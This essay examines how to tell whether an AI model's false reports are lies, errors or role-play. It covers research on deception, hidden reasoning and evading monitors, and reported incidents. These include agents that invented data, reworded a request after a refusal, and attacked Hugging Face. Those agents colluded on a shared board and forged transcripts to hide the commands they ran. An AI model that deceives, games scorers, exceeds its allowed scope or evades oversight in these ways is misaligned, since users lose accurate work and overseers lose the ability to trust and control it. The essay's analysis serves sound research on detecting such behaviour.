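The table is based on the assumption that an agent that wants to mislead is competent enough to stop when misleading has no point. Behaviour alone can't confirm this. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that even with complete knowledge of an agent's behaviour, an observer can't separate what the agent wants from how well it pursues it. Their paper is about machines that learn people's preferences by watching them, but the proof doesn't depend on the agent being human.

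A policy, π, specifies what an agent does in every state. A reward function, R, gives the value the agent places on each action in each state. A planner, p, turns a reward function into a policy, and contains all of the agent's skill, mistakes and biases. A planner and a reward function explain the agent's behaviour if p(R) = π.

Consider a very simple agent that writes "fixed" both when the tests pass and when they fail. Many pairs explain this policy:

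| What the agent values | How it chooses |
|---|---|
| Having its work accepted | Competently |
| Accurate reports | Competently, except that it never notices a failed test |
| Nothing | Writes "fixed" whatever it values |
| Writing "fixed" in every state | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| Not writing "fixed" in any state | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |

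The first row describes something like a lie and the second an error. Any reward function can explain any policy, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs the observed policy. More observation won't help, because the proof already assumes the observer knows what the agent would do in every state.

Most people would dismiss the last three rows as contrived, perhaps because simpler explanations seem available. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the pair. Their argument runs as follows:

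1. Any pair that explains the policy also generates it, since one can run the planner on the reward function. So no such pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. A short program can construct each of the last three pairs from the policy.
3. So those pairs are among the simplest explanations.

They also showed that reversing both the planner and the reward function yields the same policy with hardly any added complexity. Describing an agent as wanting its work accepted and choosing well is therefore about as simple as describing it as wanting its work rejected and always making the choice that best prevents rejection. Simplicity gives us no reason to prefer the first description.

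These results depend on the programming language, since someone could design a language that expresses the sensible explanation in a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann restrict them to languages that express a few basic operations briefly. They conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is more complex than the contrived ones. They argue that a believable account of a person must describe each bias in detail. For example, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affect how much they will pay for things, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. If the conjecture is wrong, simplicity might favour a sensible account over those in the third and fourth rows, but still not over its mirror image.

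People still judge each other's aims all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share "normative assumptions" that we didn't learn from observation alone, such as beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. With such assumptions, experiments become useful again. If a colleague reads test logs correctly on all other days, we assume they could read today's, so we doubt that a false report was an honest misreading.

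This reply works less well for language models, which may solve a hard problem and then fail at an easy one. A developer who assumes that competence on one task carries over to the next will sometimes mistake an error for a lie. However, the proof covers only behaviour. A developer can also examine or change a model's activations, or look up what its training rewarded, none of which appears in the policy. If the network represents test 12 as failing while the agent writes "all tests pass", a misreading is much less likely, provided the method for reading the network is reliable.

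### Definitions that require intention

The computer scientist Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues proposed a definition of deception in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023) that includes intention but doesn't require anything like human consciousness. A system deceives someone about a claim if three conditions hold:

1. The system intentionally causes the person to believe the claim.
2. The claim is false.
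3. The system doesn't believe the claim.

They define a system as believing a claim if it acts as though it had observed that the claim was true, and would have acted differently had it observed that the claim was false. An agent that does the same thing whether test 12 passes or fails has no belief about test 12. The third condition would then hold for a guess or a habit as well as for a lie, so the full definition depends heavily on intention.

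To decide whether a system intended an effect, we ask whether it would have acted differently if that effect were already guaranteed. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), also by Ward and colleagues, develops this test further. Suppose a repair has failed, and the developer will accept the work only if the agent reports success. Agent A values having its work accepted at 10 points and an accurate report at 1. Agent B values only writing a success message, at 1 point.

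| Situation | Value of reporting success | Value of admitting failure |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A, ordinary conditions | 10 | 1 |
| Agent A, acceptance guaranteed | 10 | 11 |
| Agent B, ordinary conditions | 1 | 0 |
| Agent B, acceptance guaranteed | 1 | 0 |

Both agents normally report success. If their work were sure to be accepted, agent A would admit failure, so its false report was a means of getting the work accepted. Agent B would still report success, so acceptance was only a side effect of its report.

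An agent can intend its report to be accepted without intending anyone to believe something false. If a program automatically accepts any report that contains the word "fixed", an agent might write the word just to get past the program, whatever the developer ends up believing. Testing whether the agent intends to deceive the developer would require guaranteeing that the developer holds the false belief regardless of the report, while keeping everything else the same. This is harder to arrange than guaranteed acceptance.

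The test also assumes that the agent believes the guarantee. An agent that suspects a trick may continue to lie, and one that lies out of habit when a request takes its usual form may stop just because the developer added an unfamiliar sentence. The points in the example are stipulated, but with a real agent the developer has to infer them from behaviour, which again requires separating aims from competence. The definition is still useful, because the developer can use it to choose which change of conditions to try, and because an agent that meets it will probably report honestly once lying no longer benefits it.

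### Whether models have beliefs

Some philosophers doubt that a model can believe that test 12 failed. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann examined two methods meant to find a model's beliefs in its activations. The methods did poorly after simple changes, such as adding "not" to the statements. But Levinstein and Herrmann also rejected a common argument that models can't have beliefs because developers train them only to predict text. Natural selection favoured only survival and reproduction, yet animals developed ways of tracking the truth because that helped. Tracking the truth might help a model predict text too, so they treat whether models have beliefs as an empirical question.

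A year later, in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, they proposed four requirements for something in a network to count as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. For test 12, accuracy would mean that the network's representation of the result usually matches the actual result, and coherence that it fits with related representations, such as whether all the tests passed. Uniformity would mean that the same kind of representation works for other tests and other subjects, and use that changing the representation changes what the agent does. A probe that distinguishes true from false statements meets only part of this standard, because the model might not use what the probe detects.

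Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) argue in *Role Play with Large Language Models* that it is safer to think of a chatbot as playing a character. In one of their examples, the model plays twenty questions as the player who thinks of an object. When the user gives up, the model names an object that fits its earlier answers. If the user regenerates that last answer, the model may name a different object that also fits. A person who played this way would be pretending to have an object in mind, but the model never chose an object, so it isn't hiding one.

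They say a model may make a false statement because its training text is outdated, because it is making something up, or because it is playing a character who deceives. These correspond roughly to the error, the guess and the role in the list above. They also warn that even a model that is only playing a hostile character may do real damage if it can use software.

Others think this view underestimates language models. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) argues that they satisfy the main conditions that several philosophical theories set for representing the world. It finds the evidence inconclusive on whether models also have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires seem to require.

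Unlike the player of twenty questions, the coding agent has a fact to represent, because its log contains the result of test 12, and it can give the same answer however often the developer asks. It may therefore be easier to show that the agent has something like a belief about test 12 than that it has beliefs in general. It is harder to establish whether the agent has a stable aim and reports success in order to achieve it.

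### Statements with and without pressure

One way to look for lies is to ask a model the same question with and without a reason to answer falsely. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) does this with more than 1,500 examples. According to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), MASK elicits a model's belief and then tests whether the model contradicts it under pressure to lie. In some examples, the system prompt privately gives the model facts and encourages it to tell the user something else. In others, the model has to continue a draft containing falsehoods, supply false figures, or defend a falsehood it has already generated.

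Comparing a model's answers with and without pressure separates honesty from accuracy. Suppose a small model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly without pressure, then contradicts 30 of its answers under pressure. A larger model answers 90 correctly and also contradicts 30. The larger model is more accurate but no more honest. Ren and colleagues found this pattern in the models they tested. Most of the leading models also did well on existing tests of truthfulness but lied substantially under pressure.

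MASK excludes simple errors, because a model with a mistaken belief should give the same wrong answer with and without pressure. It is much less able to separate lies from false statements that a model makes because it was told to deliver a message or play a role. The pressure usually comes from the prompt, and a model that writes disinformation on request may be doing what a novelist does when writing a dishonest character. This distinction may matter little to a developer whose product has a badly written system prompt, since users will receive the false statement either way, but it matters for predicting what the model will do without such a prompt.

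The developer could use the same comparison on the coding agent by giving the log to a fresh copy and asking whether test 12 passed. If the copy answers that the test failed, the agent could have known this too. But the agent might still have overlooked that line during a long repair, when the log was one of many documents.

According to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025), this uncertainty affects the whole study of lie detection. To evaluate a detector of strategic deception, researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and the paper argues that they currently lack such examples. It considers several workarounds and finds them valuable but insufficient on their own.

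Mislabelled intent can lead researchers to choose the worse of two deception detectors. Suppose they label 100 false statements as deceptive, but 40 of them are really role-play or habit. A detector that flagged only genuine deception would flag 60 and appear to miss 40%. A cruder detector that flagged every false statement would appear to miss none. If neither flagged any honest statements, the researchers would choose the cruder one.

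### Whether a model's reasoning reveals its motive

A model's motive might appear in the reasoning it writes before its answer, but that reasoning can leave out what influenced the answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., Anthropic, 2025) tested this by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When the models changed their answers to match the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39% of the time.

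They also trained a model in settings where it could earn reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. It learned to exploit the flaw almost every time, but in most settings its reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

Reasoning that doesn't mention a motive is only weak evidence that the motive was absent. Suppose that reasoning mentions an influence in 25% of cases where the influence affected the answer, and in 1% of cases where it didn't. A mention then has a likelihood ratio of 25, while no mention has a ratio of about 0.76, which would lower a 50% probability that the influence affected the answer to only 43%.

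The absence of any stated intent in a model's reasoning may be more informative when the task is hard. A model can follow a hint without working anything out, but a complicated deception may require written planning. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, Emmons and colleagues (2025) found that models had trouble hiding their purposes from a monitor on tasks they couldn't do without written reasoning. This gives some reason to expect a long, elaborate scheme to leave traces in the text, but a short false report may leave none because it doesn't need such planning.

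A model's explanation after an act is a different kind of evidence from its reasoning beforehand. When a developer asks an agent why it said the bug was fixed, the agent generates an answer from the conversation so far, and an apology or confession is a natural continuation after an accusation. Suppose an agent confesses to misleading the developer after 80% of its lies and 60% of its other false reports. If 10% of its false reports are lies, a confession raises the probability that a false report was a lie from 10% to only about 13%.

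### Incidents that users report

Researchers have faced a similar problem with animals. In the 1970s, several teams taught signs to apes and reported that the animals were mastering language. Recordings of one chimpanzee, Nim, later suggested that he was often imitating what his teachers had just signed. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare this work with research on AI "scheming", in which an AI covertly and strategically pursues aims that conflict with those of its developers or users. They warn against repeating three mistakes from the ape research: attributing too many human traits to other agents, relying too much on anecdotes, and failing to state a clear theory.

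In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) accept that laboratory scenarios may be artificial, may encourage the model to play a villain, and may show only what it can do when prompted. The researchers, from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, therefore collected evidence from ordinary use. They gathered about 3.4 million posts from X that mentioned AI and some problem and included a picture or a link to a conversation. One language model removed clearly irrelevant posts, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored the remaining 183,420 from 0 to 9 for evidence of scheming. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 698 incidents from October 2025 to March 2026 with a score of at least 5.

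| Score | Incidents |
|---|---|
| 5 | 516 |
| 6 | 152 |
| 7 | 29 |
| 8 | 1 |
| 9 | 0 |

Of the study's 698 incidents, 74% scored 5, the lowest qualifying score. A 5 means that scheming-related behaviour seems more plausible than a mundane explanation, but the evidence is partial, the behaviour is minor or there is some doubt about credibility. "Scheming-related" also includes acts that went against a user's wishes with no attempt at concealment, so the 698 incidents are not a count of lies. The news site Common Dreams nonetheless reported the study as showing that chatbots were increasingly "going rogue".

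Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 to 319, while posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say this may reflect a greater tendency to scheme, more use of agents, or people getting better at noticing and documenting such behaviour.

On a set of 52 posts, Claude's scores agreed with those of two human experts slightly more than the experts' scores agreed with each other (0.77 against 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement). This is good evidence that Claude's scores match expert opinion, but it can't show that the experts are right about the purpose behind the posts, because humans and models may share the assumptions that make scheming seem the more plausible explanation.

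In one incident that closely resembles the coding agent's false report, a user's agent called CofounderGPT repeatedly claimed to have fixed a dashboard bug, then made up data so that the fix would seem to work. It said it did this "so you'd stop being angry". The study lists this case under strategic deception, along with the other three in the table. All four accounts depend on the users' posts being genuine.

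| Incident | What the post supports about conduct | What it supports about purpose |
|---|---|---|
| CofounderGPT and the dashboard | Repeated false reports and invented data | The agent gave a motive, but a habit of satisfying users would also fit |
| Claude Opus 4.6 claimed to have saved files, and confirmed it when the user asked twice | False reports and lost data | Very little, since an error or a guess would fit |
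| Gemini refused to transcribe a video, and Claude Code then described the task as help for people with hearing impairments | A misleading request, changed after a refusal | The change suggests that the aim was to get the transcript |
| Gemini used stored personal details and denied it | A false account of where it got the information | Its reasoning planned the concealment before the answer |

The last case is the most likely to be a lie, because the reasoning contains both the truth and a plan to hide it. The dashboard case is less clear. Invented data is harder to explain as a misreading than a false sentence is, but an agent that can't get real figures to appear might use made-up ones as placeholders, as programmers do. The stated motive doesn't establish that the agent meant to deceive, because a model could easily generate that explanation when replying to an angry user.

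Extra records can narrow down the possible explanations. In the only incident that scored 8, an agent offered a change to matplotlib, a widely used programming library, and a volunteer maintainer rejected it. The agent then published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. The agent's owner later released its system prompt, which contained no instruction to do anything like this. That makes a direct instruction unlikely, though the agent may still have been following a pattern from the many online quarrels in its training text.

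Collecting cases from ordinary use doesn't rule out role-play either, because a model can apparently mistake real use for an experiment. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found several conversations in which a model reasoned as if a real user's request were a test or an invented scenario.

Other collections define their categories partly by intent. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists 44 cases in its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* in which agents "deliberately" acted against their users' intentions, 25 of them with elements of both overreach and deception. It scores overreach by how far an agent "knowingly" exceeded its task. The list includes only cases that METR had already judged to be deliberate, so a reader who wants to know whether agents do such things deliberately needs the evidence for each case.

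### OpenAI's agents in July 2026

In the best-documented case so far, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that requires them to break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a secret string called a flag. An estimated 30–40% of the target programs can't be broken into that way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared software store.

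METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on more than 70,000 of these messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' reasoning. About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 took part in the attack. These records are strong evidence of what the agents did. METR traced a random sample of messages to the agents that wrote them and estimated that the agents in its dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Many of their transcripts had gaps, so METR had records of a little over 90% of the agents' activity there.

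The account of the agents' purpose changed as more evidence became available. The Decoder, a technology news site, had earlier written that, according to OpenAI, the agents broke in to steal the benchmark's solutions. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many had already worked out how to generate the flag, but they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. METR had other AI agents classify the reasons in the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest period, allowing more than one reason per agent.

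| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

In the classification, the scorer was the main motive for about 60 of the 100, and solutions or other agents' records were the main motive for about 30. The attack looks the same under either motive, and nobody could have told from the stolen files alone which mattered more.

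Some of the five explanations fit this record badly. The agents were instructed to use only the specified weakness, and they often acknowledged in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was out of bounds. One agent wrote: "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." At least in such cases, the agent hadn't simply misunderstood what it was allowed to do. Instructions may still have played a part, because agents received assignments from one another, and an OpenAI researcher noted that training had taught them to collaborate in some settings.

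The agents developed a way to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another, and at least 96 transcripts contain signs of its use, mostly in small trials. This could gain them nothing in the evaluation, because OpenAI had no scorer that read transcripts and an agent could have passed just by submitting the flag it had worked out. The agents' mistaken expectation that a scorer would read the transcripts explains their efforts to falsify them much better than any actual benefit does, which is a reason to attribute something like a belief to the agents.

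The record also contains something close to Ward and colleagues' test. An agent that coordinated much of the cheating hoped that Hugging Face's computers would give access to the programs it had to break into. The agents it sent to look found no connection, and it seemed to lose interest in the attack. We would expect this if the attack was a means to an end. But its transcript ends soon afterwards, so the agent may just have run out of budget.

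It is less clear whom the agents meant to deceive. They often reasoned about evading automatic checks, but METR's searches turned up only rare, weak signs that they meant to evade people. In one of the strongest examples, an agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under the title "Draft: CI diagnostics". The title was misleading, but the agent may have written it with a human reviewer, a security program or neither in mind.

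METR could learn a lot about the agents' motives because they discussed cheating openly in their reasoning. They seemed to expect a scorer to read their actions but not their reasoning, so they had little reason to disguise their reasoning. Chen and colleagues' results still apply to whatever the reasoning left out. METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts, and about 5% of the agents involved were also GPT-5.6 Sol. The model tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and METR could not rule out that its account was misleading. The researchers did not have time to check its classification of motives in detail.

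The record supports the claim that the agents acted with purpose, in the sense that they chose steps for a result they expected. It doesn't show where that purpose came from, because the investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. One could test the explanation by convincing the same agents that no scorer would read their transcripts and seeing whether they still tried to falsify them. METR could not try this because it had no access to the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated after the attack.
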